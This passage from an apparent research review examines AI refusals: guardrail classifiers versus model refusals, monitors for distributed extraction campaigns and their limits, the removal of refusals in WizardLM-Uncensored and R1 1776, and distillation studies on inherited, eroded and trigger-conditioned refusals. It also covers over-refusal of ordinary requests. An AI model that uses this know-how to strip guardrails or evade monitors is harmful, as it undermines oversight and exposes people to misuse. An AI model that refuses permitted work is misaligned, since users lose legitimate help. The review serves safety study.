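Yao and colleagues describe a guardrail as a component that corrects or rejects the model's draft reply, but a refusal can also come from the model itself. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran their own systems to count the two kinds of refusal separately. In one experiment, they placed the WildGuard classifier in front of two open-weight models and calculated its share of all refusals.

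When the researchers sent disguised harmful requests as text, the WildGuard classifier blocked 28 to 30 out of 100 and the models refused another 34 to 44, so WildGuard accounted for 41% to 45% of all refusals. It accounted for none when the requests came through a channel it does not read, and for 99% when the researchers showed it the plain request behind the disguise, which a working system would not have. In another test, one protected system refused all 100 requests and another refused 91. The first system's classifier produced 99 of its refusals, and the second system's classifier produced none.

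A surrogate trained on these refusals would imitate a different mixture of classifier and model each time, and its trainer would have no obvious way of knowing which mixture. However, an outsider can sometimes tell the two apart. *Behind the Refusal* (Hackett and Garraghan, 2026) reports distinguishing classifier blocks from model refusals with an average F1 of 98%, and *Peering Behind the Shield* (2026) describes a test that identifies which of four open-source guardrails a system uses. Better sorting of refusals by source would make the collected data cleaner, but the collector would still have to learn where each boundary lies.

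### Detecting the queries

Yao and colleagues suggest monitoring for suspicious patterns of queries, withholding or obscuring replies to risky queries, and changing the guardrail's rules over time. They did not test any of these defenses.

Monitoring could identify a collector by how often their requests are refused. The most informative requests have an even chance of refusal, so an efficient collector would be refused about half the time, which is unlikely for an ordinary user. Rate limits also help, since an account limited to 100 requests a day would need almost three years to send 100,000. But a thousand such accounts could send them in a day, and companies have reported campaigns that used more accounts than that.

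*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested whether a provider could spot such a group from its queries alone. Khilar added simulated campaigns to real chat logs. Each campaign used 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 queries a week, with no account busier than a typical user's. Monitors that examined one account at a time caught almost nothing. Monitors that searched all accounts for groups that shared unusual topics caught the simplest campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. When the colluding accounts mixed in ordinary requests, the best of these monitors still caught them in 50% to 96% of weeks.

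The conditions favored the defender, since the colluding accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts observed. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable, and fifty accounts among 100,000 would be only 0.05%. Detection also fell sharply if the past traffic used to set the alarm threshold already contained the campaign. These campaigns collected answers to mathematics and programming questions, so the results may not carry over to harvesting refusals, where the requests would probably look stranger.

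Harmless groups that behave like a campaign put a firmer limit on how many campaigns the monitor can catch. Let *π* be the chance that such a group appears in a given week, and *q* the chance that the monitor catches a real campaign. If both send statistically identical queries, the monitor flags the harmless group with the same probability *q*, so at least *πq* of ordinary weeks have a false alarm. To keep the false alarm rate at or below *α*, the provider must accept *q* ≤ *α*/*π*. With *α* at 1% and *π* at 10%, the monitor can catch at most one campaign in ten.

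For a refusal harvest, the harmless group would be safety researchers such as Jordan, who screened six commercial models using the same procedure as a hostile harvest. Khilar found a similar overlap for mathematics: harmless groups running a standard test from several accounts set off one monitor in about 80% of weeks, as often as the campaigns did. Khilar therefore recommends that a person review each alarm before the provider acts on it. Khilar also mentions defenses from 2026 that do not depend on detection, such as honeypots and a way of generating replies that makes them less useful for training when someone pools them from many accounts.

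Changing the rules over time would make a copy go out of date, but it would also make the system less predictable for ordinary users. Companies already change the rules to some extent whenever they release a new model, as RefusalBench showed by finding differences between successive Claude versions.

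## Two released models built to refuse less: WizardLM-Uncensored and R1 1776

Yao and colleagues used commercial systems to train a stronger guardrail into a small model, whereas the developers of two well-known open-weight models wanted theirs to refuse less. In May 2023 Eric Hartford, a programmer, released WizardLM-Uncensored, which he had trained on ChatGPT's answers after deleting the refusals. In February 2025 Perplexity, an AI search company, released R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to discuss subjects censored in China. Hartford's model never had a trained-in guardrail to remove, although people call both models "uncensored".

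### The refusals in WizardLM's data

The original WizardLM came out of an attempt to produce difficult training examples without paying people to write them. Xu, Sun and colleagues (*WizardLM*, 2024) took 52,000 simple instructions, had the teacher, ChatGPT, rewrite them into harder ones over four rounds, and collected its answers. About 624,000 requests produced 250,000 examples. The researchers fine-tuned the student, Meta's base model LLaMA, on 70,000 of those.

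Xu and colleagues rejected a rewritten instruction if ChatGPT's answer contained "sorry" and ran to fewer than 80 words, which they took as a sign that ChatGPT was struggling with the instruction. Some refusals still reached the training data. Hartford quotes one in *Uncensored Models*. The user sets a puzzle in which a spy must hide the words "MEET ME TONIGHT" in the last letters of some quotations about success, and ChatGPT declines, treating the puzzle as a request for help with espionage.

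Hartford argues that a student trained on such examples learns when to refuse and how to phrase a refusal. He says alignment, meaning whatever makes a model decline or slant its answers, passes from ChatGPT to open models "like a big brother teaching little brother". To prevent this, he deleted the refusals and the answers he considered biased or moralizing, then trained LLaMA on the rest.

Willison, in *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils*, found that Hartford had deleted 15,026 of the 70,000 examples, or about 21%. Not all of them were refusals, because the filter searched the answers for a list of phrases. It also removed a reply in which ChatGPT apologized because the user had asked about a text without including it. Hartford did not need to know which subjects ChatGPT refused to use this method, and he never mapped them.

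### A student with little to unlearn

Hartford made WizardLM-Uncensored by going back to LLaMA, which had no safety training, and repeating WizardLM's original training procedure with fewer examples. He removed no refusals from the student, because it had never been taught to refuse. *Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech* (Thompson, 2023), a New York Times article, describes the model as a version of WizardLM "retrained to counteract its moderation layer", which wrongly suggests that he trained the refusals out of WizardLM itself.

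Hartford therefore made no use of ChatGPT's refusals. He had to remove them only because he was reusing somebody else's data, and his method doesn't help someone whose student model already has safety training.

WizardLM-Uncensored still refused some requests. In The New York Times' tests, it declined to explain how to build a bomb, though it gave detailed instructions for using drugs and suggested ways to harm people. Hartford's list of phrases may have missed some refusals in the training data. Some of the model's refusals may also come from LLaMA itself, because base models refuse more often than one might expect.

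In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and to the chat models built from them. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the chat models refused 90%. LLaMA 7B, the starting point for one version of Hartford's model, refused about half. Meta collected the web data used to train it before ChatGPT came out, so it can hardly have learned to refuse from ChatGPT. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations.

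These rates are rough because Kissane and colleagues counted refusals by matching phrases at the start of the reply, and because base models are very sensitive to prompt format. In a follow-up test, Pythia, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when given a plain prompt. When the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, often by claiming not to understand. LLaMA probably had a weak and erratic tendency to refuse, which ordinary WizardLM training would have strengthened and Hartford's did not.

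Nobody measured how much difference the deletions made. Hartford suggests asking the model for insults, and journalists tried a handful of prompts. A proper test would compare the refusal rates of LLaMA trained on three datasets: the full data, Hartford's filtered data, and the full data minus 15,026 randomly chosen examples. The random deletions are needed to separate the effect of losing refusals from the effect of losing a fifth of the data. Researchers have since run controlled tests of inheritance on other models.

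### Hartford's reasons and the objections to them

Hartford complains that ChatGPT reflects American popular opinion and law and, in his view, liberal politics. He thinks every religious and political group should be able to have its own model. A commenter on his post asked how he could identify biased answers automatically, and whether he would just be introducing his own bias. This is a good objection, because searching for a list of phrases can catch apologies but can't determine whether an answer about taxation leans left.

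His argument that refusals obstruct legitimate work is stronger. A novelist may need to write a convincing murderer, and the spy puzzle shows that ChatGPT could mistake a word game for a crime. But this argument supports removing only mistaken refusals, and he tried to delete every refusal, including those he would presumably have thought correct.

He also argues from ownership that a model on a person's computer should do what that person wants, just as their toaster and car do. This argument is about who controls the model and leaves out anyone the owner might harm with it. Thompson reports experts' warnings that such models could produce descriptions of child sexual abuse, hateful tracts and false information. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the concern "completely legitimate" but asked what remedy would suit a society that prizes free speech. Hartford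 had GPT-4 write arguments for and against his post, and even the text in his favor included the concession that misuse by extremists was a real worry.

Hartford's most practical argument is that an unrestricted model lets each organization add the restrictions it wants. In 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, he says that whoever runs a service should be responsible for alignment, so that a Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood can each have a suitable assistant. He accepts that popular public services should resist dangerous questions. His argument works for organizations that add restrictions, but someone who downloads the model for private use can leave them out.

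He adds that "the information is already in the base model". If so, his training data taught the model nothing dangerous, but the refusals he left out would have been much of what kept users from getting that information.

### How Perplexity mapped R1's political limits

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of reasoning before its answer, and DeepSeek released its weights. The model had a trained-in guardrail. BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* cites a study in which R1 refused 85% of questions on politically controversial subjects. According to the same article, a 2023 Chinese measure forbids models to produce content that "damages the unity of the country and social harmony".

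R1 often avoids these subjects without refusing in the usual sense. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) assembled 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored. R1 responded to 97.3% of them with a stock answer praising China or its government's position, and said it could not answer the other 2.7%. A filter like Hartford's, which looked for stock phrases of apology and moralizing, would have missed most of these responses.

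Perplexity announced R1 1776 on February 18, 2025, according to TestingCatalog. Perplexity selected the training prompts by topic rather than by phrase. Human experts named about 300 topics censored in China, and Perplexity built a classifier to recognize them in several languages. It used the classifier to pick out 40,000 user prompts, paired them with factual answers, and fine-tuned R1 on the pairs.

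Published accounts differ on how Perplexity chose the prompts. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that the classifier marked them as sensitive, while The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that they had already drawn censored replies. If Perplexity chose the prompts by those replies, it harvested the student's own refusals and evasions, whereas choosing by topic alone required no record of refusals beyond what its experts knew. Neither account mentions refusals collected from a teacher.

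The answers were harder to get than the prompts. The Decoder reports that finding accurate, well-reasoned replies was one of Perplexity's biggest challenges, and that the company has not disclosed where they came from. If another model wrote them, a teacher's answers, rather than its refusals, helped remove this guardrail.

### Whether another model's refusals would have helped

Harvesting refusals from an American model would have revealed little about R1's political limits. Naseh and colleagues built a list of prompts that R1 censors, discarding any that OpenAI's o3-mini, GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3 8B flagged as unsafe or harmful. This left 10,030 prompts. An older set of 1,156 prompts about China was much less useful for isolating R1's political censorship, because o3-mini also declined about 83% of them. Many asked for something harmful that happened to involve China.

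Naseh and colleagues call limits that most developers share "global censorship" and limits specific to one model "local censorship". R1's closest relatives did not share all of its local limits. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4% of the 10,030 prompts. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of them when run from its downloaded weights, although Alibaba's website was much stricter. The comparison favors these two models because the prompts were selected as ones that R1 censors. R1 might look more open on a list built around QwQ's refusals. Still, a map of either model's limits probably could not have replaced a direct test of R1.

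How often R1 censors also depends on the language of the question. Naseh and colleagues translated their prompts and found that R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. Someone who collected refusals only in Farsi would have greatly underestimated how often R1 censors in English.

### Whether the retraining worked

Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes the company's evaluation of the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges estimated how likely the model was to evade a question or give a sanitized answer. Perplexity also reports that the retrained model matched the original on tests of mathematics and reasoning.

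Naseh and colleagues independently checked the first result and found that R1 1776 censored none of its answers to their 10,030 prompts. For 600 of the prompts, they then compared its answers with those the original R1 gave after they bypassed its censorship. GPT-4.1 rated the original R1's answer more factual 58% of the time, and o3 did so 62.5% of the time. With 600 comparisons, chance alone would rarely produce a split as large as 58 to 42.

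In one example, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of the manifesto Charter 08. GPT-4.1 rated both statements false, with the explanation that Qin had signed the manifesto but not written it. The judges were AI models and could be wrong. The comparison also leaves out the stock answers that ordinary users of R1 would usually have received. Still, R1 seems to have contained more information about these subjects than appeared in its replies, and retraining it to discuss them did not make it more accurate.

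R1 1776 did less well in Chinese. A developer known as xlr8harder gave several models 50 requests critical of the Chinese government, and BusinessGhana reports that R1 1776 refused many of those phrased in Chinese. The report dates from March 2025, when Perplexity's own service had a fault that may have contributed to the refusals.

### An audit of forbidden topics

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used an automated audit to find that fault. Perplexity's test set could reveal censorship only of subjects somebody had thought to include, so they wanted to list the topics a model refuses without knowing them beforehand. Their program takes candidate topics from the model's own output, uses each one to find others, and separately checks whether the model refuses requests about them.

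To find out how much such a search would miss, they tried it on Tulu 3 8B, an open model whose published safety training data covers 36 topics. The search recovered 30 of them (83%) according to the paper's detailed results, though the abstract gives 31. Asking Tulu directly what it refuses recovered 28 and took fewer prompts. Most of the topics both methods missed were harmless requests that treat Tulu as a person, such as asking it to share a dream, which its developers had also trained it to decline.

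The crawl found that a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, made by training Meta's Llama 3.3 on R1's output, refused topics including Taiwan and Tibet, protests, human rights, the Chinese political system and the COVID-19 pandemic. Asking the model directly for a list of forbidden topics revealed none of its political limits. The models in the study mostly agreed on illegal activities but differed sharply on politics.

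Naseh and colleagues also tested DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model and found censorship in only 0.15% of their prompts, most of which were questions from Reddit and Twitter. Rager and colleagues had the model write its own requests on each topic, and counted the topic as refused if it declined to write them or to answer them at least half the time. These differences may explain some of the disagreement, but the gap is so wide that neither result reliably shows how often ordinary users would be refused.

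Rager and colleagues then examined the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. The original model refused none of the political topics, but after compression it refused ten groups of them. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the compressed model said it could not answer. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the uncompressed model but had been running the compressed one in its paid service. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

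Quantization, the compression used here, stores each parameter less precisely to save memory, in this case with 8 bits instead of 16. Eight bits allow 256 different values, so if a model's parameters ran from −1 to 1, neighboring values would be about 0.008 apart. If retraining had moved a parameter by 0.002, the old and new values would round to the same number about three times in four, erasing the change. Otherwise, rounding would enlarge the change to about 0.008. If Perplexity's retraining consisted of many small changes like this, compression could have erased or distorted enough of them for the older behavior to return.

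Whatever the exact cause, the refusals must have survived in some form inside R1 1776, because compression adds no new training. Perplexity had changed the model's behavior without erasing what DeepSeek had taught it. Compressing WizardLM-Uncensored could not bring back ChatGPT's refusals, because the student was never trained on them, except for any that Hartford's filter missed.

### What a list of refusals leaves out

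Most of the censorship that Naseh and colleagues found in R1 took the form of answers rather than refusals, so an audit that counts only refusals would miss it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a related pattern. Words related to the prompt appeared more often in R1's reasoning than in its final answer for nearly all of the 99 topics with the most articles in an archive of writing censored in China. A reader who saw only the answer might not notice that anything was missing.

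American models also have slants that a record of refusals would not show. Fortune (2026) describes a study that put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and English. Raters found the Chinese answer more favorable to China's leaders and institutions 88.2% of the time for Claude Opus and 84% for GPT-4o. American models refuse political questions too. In *Model Audit*, which tested newer models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the political prompts, slightly more than DeepSeek V4 Pro's 22.5%.

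The crawl also can't show why a model refuses. Rager and colleagues point out that a developer may have trained in a refusal deliberately, or the model may have generalized too far from other examples. Telling these apart requires the training data, which most developers keep private.

### Who can use the map

Rager and colleagues want users and policymakers to know which views a model leaves out. Perplexity used its map to retrain a model. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) used questions written by US Army and special forces veterans to reduce refusals of legitimate military requests. Someone who wanted a model to help with a crime could also start by finding out what it refuses. Others could use the prompts that Naseh and colleagues collected to teach another model to censor the same subjects. Anthropic has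 accused DeepSeek of using Claude for something similar.

How much a map helps depends on what its user already knows. A criminal doesn't need an audit to learn that chatbots refuse to help make weapons, because companies publish rules against it. Someone who asks R1 about Taiwan and gets a confident official answer may not know that other models would answer differently. A list of topics therefore helps that person more than the criminal. A record of exactly which requests a model answers on a dangerous subject could help the criminal, but political audits don't need to collect one.

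Rager and colleagues acknowledge that publishing an audit also carries a risk, because a developer who knows how the audit works can train a model to pass it while leaving the censorship in place. They published anyway, partly because other researchers had already described similar techniques and partly because they thought public awareness mattered more.

Any such map will need updating when the model changes. In June 2025, China Media Project (2025) asked DeepSeek's updated R1 about China's territorial disputes in the South China Sea. Four months earlier, R1's reply had been detailed, with a mild official slant. The updated model's reply was less detailed and defended China's claims much more firmly, so Perplexity's map from February no longer described the model that DeepSeek was offering.

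## Does a student inherit its teacher's refusals?

Hartford deleted ChatGPT's refusals because he expected a student to copy them, but he never tested whether it would. Several research teams have since measured how often students give harmful answers before and after training on a teacher's output. The results depend heavily on what the training data contained.

### Students that saw only harmless answers

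A collector who deletes every refusal, or asks only harmless questions, is left with ordinary helpful answers. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on 25,000 such answers from Meditron-7B, a small medical model. They then gave 50 harmful medical prompts to the teacher, the student and the original Llama. A classifier rated 86% of the student's replies unsafe, compared with 66% of the teacher's and 46% of the original Llama's.

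Jahan and Sun conclude that a student inherits its teacher's medical skill but not its safety. But this teacher had little safety to pass on. On a larger test of 5,000 prompts, which a model had paraphrased from a smaller set, the unsafe rate was 49% for the teacher, 48% for the original Llama and 65% for the student. The teacher's abstention and unsafe rates in the smaller test are also hard to reconcile. It reportedly gave a substantive answer to only 14% of the 50 prompts, so at least 52% of its replies must have counted as both abstentions and unsafe.

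It is also unclear how much the student learned from Meditron itself. On harmless questions, its answers were closer in meaning to the original Llama's than to Meditron's. Its rate of unsafe output rose from 76% after training on 5,000 answers to 86% after 10,000, but medical answers from any source might have had the same effect. A base model often responds to a question with something irrelevant, and training it on answers makes its responses more useful, including its responses to harmful questions. To rule this out, Jahan and Sun would have needed to train another student on answers that didn't come from Meditron.

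Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They took three small chat models that already had safety training and trained them on a public set of about 15,000 harmless instructions. One version of each student learned only from the dataset's reference answers, while another also learned from a larger model of the same family. The table shows attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests.

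| Student | Test | Before training | Reference answers only | With a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

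Every figure rose even without a teacher, and in four of the six comparisons adding one changed the result by about two points or less. Much of the damage therefore comes from further training itself, which can erode a model's refusals even when every example is harmless. These students were losing refusals they already had, so the losses are poor evidence about whether a student inherits its teacher's refusals.

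The teacher made Llama and Gemma noticeably worse on HarmBench. Budathoki and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to the layout of the student's training examples, and much less to the teacher's layout. From their figures, the combination seems to matter more. The largest losses all occurred when teacher and student used the same layout. When the layouts differed, Llama and Gemma stayed within 2.3 points of their starting scores.

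### Traits that pass through harmless answers

Some traits pass from teacher to student through seemingly unrelated text, such as lists of numbers, which researchers call subliminal learning. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of the weakening in a teacher's guardrails passes to its student this way. They altered the internal activations of two chat models to suppress refusals to five different degrees, then trained students of the same family on the altered models' answers to harmless prompts. A control student learned from the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts.

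The transfer ratio compares the change in the student with the change in the teacher:

*τ* = (*S*<sub>weakened</sub> − *S*<sub>control</sub>) / (*T*<sub>weakened</sub> − *T*<sub>original</sub>),

where *S* and *T* are the attack success rates of student and teacher. A ratio of 0 means that nothing passed, and 1 means that the student changed as much as the teacher did. The table leaves out the mildest degree of suppression, which changed the teachers too little to give a reliable ratio.

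| Suppression | Llama 2 teacher | Llama 2 student | *τ* | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | *τ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | – | 4% | 6% | – |
| Mild | 14% | 1% | −0.08 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Moderate | 45% | 5% | 0.07 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Strong | 94% | 25% | 0.25 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Strongest | 97% | 33% | 0.32 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

Ordinary erosion can't explain these differences, because the control students went through the same training and hardly changed. The Llama student kept nearly all its refusals until its teacher had lost almost all of its own, while the Qwen student became steadily more compliant. The test had only 100 prompts, so the Qwen student's 60% could plausibly be anything from 50% to 69%.

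König and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test altering the activations in random directions, so some of the effect could come from disturbing the teacher in general. Part of it may also come from refusals visible in the training data. Llama 2 refuses many harmless questions, as XSTest showed. If the unaltered teacher refused a few of the harmless prompts, the control student would have trained on examples of refusal that the other students lacked. The filter for repetitive and failed replies might not have removed them.

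In that study, each student belonged to its teacher's family. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) found that a related trait can cross between families. They trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people when pursuing a business goal, and another to avoid them. The students learned only from these teachers' correct answers to the same science and reasoning questions, which included no harmful requests or refusals. Tang and Yen then gave the students decisions in which an operational goal conflicted with human safety. Granite 4.1 8B, a model from IBM, avoided the harmful option in 52% of scenarios after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and in 28% after learning from the harm-accepting one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 59% and 31%. Teachers built from a Mistral model had a weaker effect, and almost no effect on Granite.

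The students' refusals of harmful requests showed no consistent pattern of this kind. But the two Qwen teachers complied with nearly the same share of HarmBench requests, 5.5% and 5.0%, so there was almost no difference for a student to inherit. The result therefore does not show that refusals cannot pass through science answers.

Tang and Yen also looked for the part of the text that carried the trait by checking which word each teacher would have written next at each position in an answer. The teachers differed at only about 2% of positions, often on ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving those positions out of training shrank the gap between Granite's two versions from 23.5 points to 9.5, and the gap for Qwen2.5-7B from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not shrink the gap. The gap also remained when another model paraphrased every answer before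 training. A collector who searched the answers for refusals or harmful content would find nothing to delete.

Later safety training did not fully remove the trait either. One Granite student had learned from the harm-accepting teacher and another from the unmodified Qwen3-32B. After one round of preference training, each complied with only 0.5% of HarmBench requests, but the first avoided harm 66% of the time and the second 73%, a difference that a refusal test alone would not have detected.

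### Students that saw the refusals

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, deliberately tried to pass on a teacher's refusals to protect small chat models against harmful requests in languages other than English, which often get past safety training. The teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, replied to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages, and they trained three students on its replies. They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, using GPT-4o as judge. The teacher gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of these prompts.

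| Student | Before training | Trained on all replies | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

All three students gave more unsafe answers after training on a safer model's replies. Llama's increase was small enough to be due to chance, but the other two students' increases appeared again when the researchers repeated the training. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

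Some of the increase in unsafe replies occurred because Qwen3 became better at responding in Swahili. Before training, it gave irrelevant or unintelligible replies to 87% of the Swahili prompts. After training, it gave fewer of those and more unsafe ones.

Zhang and colleagues offer three explanations, which may work together. One is that many of the teacher's replies were not plain refusals. An AI judge classed 57% of the replies as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" examples, such as careful discussions of controversial history or replies that steered an unsafe role-play somewhere safer. A student that imitates the boundary examples may learn to engage with dangerous subjects without learning where the teacher would stop.

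Another explanation is that the student magnifies the teacher's own failures. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) gives this some general support. It reports that distillation passes on a teacher's errors disproportionately, and that this effect grows as the student relies more on the teacher. If o1-mini failed as often on the training prompts as on the test prompts, about 870 of its replies would have been unsafe.

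Zhang and colleagues give most weight to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task overwrites what a model learned earlier. The students' scores on a mathematics test did fall by five to eight points, but the last column of the table is evidence against forgetting as the main cause. Llama's and Qwen's mathematics scores fell about as much when they trained on simple refusals alone, yet both models became safer than before training. The content of the replies seems to have mattered more. The experiment can't separate the first two explanations, because keeping only simple refusals removes both the boundary examples and any unsafe answers.

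Keeping only simple refusals also shrank the dataset by more than 40%, and the researchers didn't report a comparison with examples deleted at random. Training on less data might explain a smaller loss of safety, but it can hardly explain why Llama's rate of unsafe answers fell to less than half its original level. That drop is the best evidence here that a student can learn to refuse from a teacher's refusals, and it supports Hartford's decision to delete them. Gemma was the exception, giving more than twice as many unsafe answers as before even when every example was a refusal.

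An earlier experiment seemed to show that safety passes easily from teacher to student. In *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on a commercial model's replies to prompts from two safety datasets, and called this stealing safety alignments. On one dataset, the average toxicity score of Llama's replies fell from 7.92 to 4.87 with ordinary training and to 3.55 with the researchers' method. On the other, it fell from 14.20 to 8.31 and 6.45, respectively.

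These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues because the two teams measured different things. The toxicity score comes from a tool that detects insults, threats and hostile language. A polite explanation of how to commit fraud would get a low score, so a lower score doesn't show that Llama refused more often. The teams probably also started with different kinds of models. Liang and colleagues describe their Llama as a pretrained model, which would have had less safety training to lose than the chat models in the multilingual study.

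A student does not necessarily inherit all of its teacher's refusals. *SafeSteer* (2026) altered a teacher so that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The student took on the teacher's safety features but did not refuse harmless instructions. A map of the teacher's refusals would therefore have been very different from a map of the student's.

### Refusals tied to a trigger

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, built teachers whose refusals were easy to trace. Each teacher answered normally unless the prompt contained a particular trigger, in which case it refused at least 98.5% of the time. The researchers then trained students on the teacher's responses to prompts that were not meant to cause a refusal. Some students learned only from the teacher's text, and others from its output probabilities.

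Students trained on text refused 1.7% of triggered prompts on average, slightly less than the 2.2% for the same models before training. Students trained on probabilities refused 20% on average, and the highest rate was 85.5%. None of these students reproduced the teacher's stock sentence word for word, so they had learned to refuse, not just to repeat that sentence.

The difference arises because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible token and then picks one. Suppose a teacher refuses whenever three common words appear together in a prompt. The chance that its reply begins with "Sorry" is 0.01% on most prompts, but 0.5% when just one of the three words is present. The collector sends 3,000 prompts, of which 300 contain one of the words.

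1. A student trained on text sees only the tokens that the teacher picked. Among the 300 prompts, it can expect one or two refusals, and there is about a one in five chance that it sees none.
2. A student trained on probabilities sees the figure of 0.5% on all 300 prompts and 0.01% on the others. It can learn that each of these words makes a refusal 50 times as likely, even if the teacher never refused.
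3. When all three words later appear together, the student may combine what it learned about each and refuse.

Both kinds of training aim at the same result. Let *p*(*y*) be the teacher's probability for token *y* and *q*(*y*) the student's. Training on text reduces −log *q*(*y*) for the one token that the teacher picked. Over a very large number of picks, this averages out at

−Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *p*(*y*) log *q*(*y*),

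which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Training on probabilities uses the whole sum at every step. In principle, then, enough text would carry the same information, but for a rare event 3,000 replies are far too few.

The results partly fit this account. The trigger made of common words transferred best, reaching 69.0% and 85.5% in the two students that were the same size as their teachers. But rare triggers, which probably never appeared in the training prompts, still reached 46% in same-size students, compared with 27% or below in smaller ones. The two same-size students started as the same model as their teachers, so closely matching the teacher's probabilities may have pulled their parameters toward the teacher's.

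Mansurov and colleagues got a different result when they trained teachers on a science test instead. Students gained an average of 4.8 points on the test from the teachers' ordinary answers, and 3.2 points from lists of numbers alone. Some of the gain from numbers was not specific to the test, because the smallest student also improved after learning from a teacher that had not been trained on it. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that test knowledge slightly changes all of a teacher's output, whereas a triggered refusal changes it only when the trigger appears.

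Ordinary refusals are also conditional on a harmful request. Harmless questions rarely trigger them, so text harvested with such questions contains little refusal behavior for a student to copy. This may also explain why weakened refusals did pass through harmless text in the experiment by König and colleagues. They altered the teacher's activations during every reply, which could leave traces in all the replies.

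An outsider who collects outputs from a commercial service usually gets only text. Zhang and colleagues had to work from text because OpenAI did not reveal o1-mini's probabilities. A company distilling its own models can also use their probabilities, so it runs a greater risk of passing on a hidden habit. Mansurov and colleagues tested models of at most four billion parameters and ran most experiments only once, so the exact rates are uncertain.

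### Refusals the student already had

A student may already refuse some requests before it learns from a teacher or gets safety training. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane et al.) reports that the base models it tested refused nearly half of harmful requests but only 3% of harmless ones, so they weren't simply failing to respond. They may have learned to refuse from other chatbots' replies in their pretraining data. Qwen2's developers, for example, included text written by earlier Qwen models. A model can therefore inherit another model's refusals without anyone intending to distill them.

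Researchers have also deliberately put refusals into pretraining data. For *Safety Pretraining* (2025), they used a model to turn harmful web pages into conversations in which an assistant declines and explains why. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), adding reflections on safety to pretraining text cut the success rate of attacks on the resulting base model from 9.9% to 2.9% in one version and 1.0% in another.

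These early refusals can be easy to disturb. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that the first few tokens of a reply strongly affect whether the base model Olmo refuses. Olmo gave harmful responses to 42.4% of unsafe requests with one opening and 0.2% with another that was almost identical. Training on thousands of helpful answers changes how a model tends to begin its replies, which might be enough to suppress these refusals. That could account for part of what happened to Jahan and Sun's student.

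### What passes from teacher to student

A student can learn to refuse from text that contains plain examples of refusals, though in the multilingual study these examples made only two of the three students safer. Replies that mix caution with help are riskier to train on. Training on a teacher's harmless answers has not been shown to pass on its refusals, and the student's own refusals often weaken during this training. Harmless answers can pass on a lack of refusals, at least when the teacher's whole manner of answering has changed and the student belongs to the same model family. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities can also pick up conditional habits that a sample of text would miss.

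Someone trying to remove a student's guardrail therefore doesn't need a teacher's refusals, and using them would probably be counterproductive. Budathoki and colleagues' students became easier to attack after training on harmless reference answers, without a teacher.

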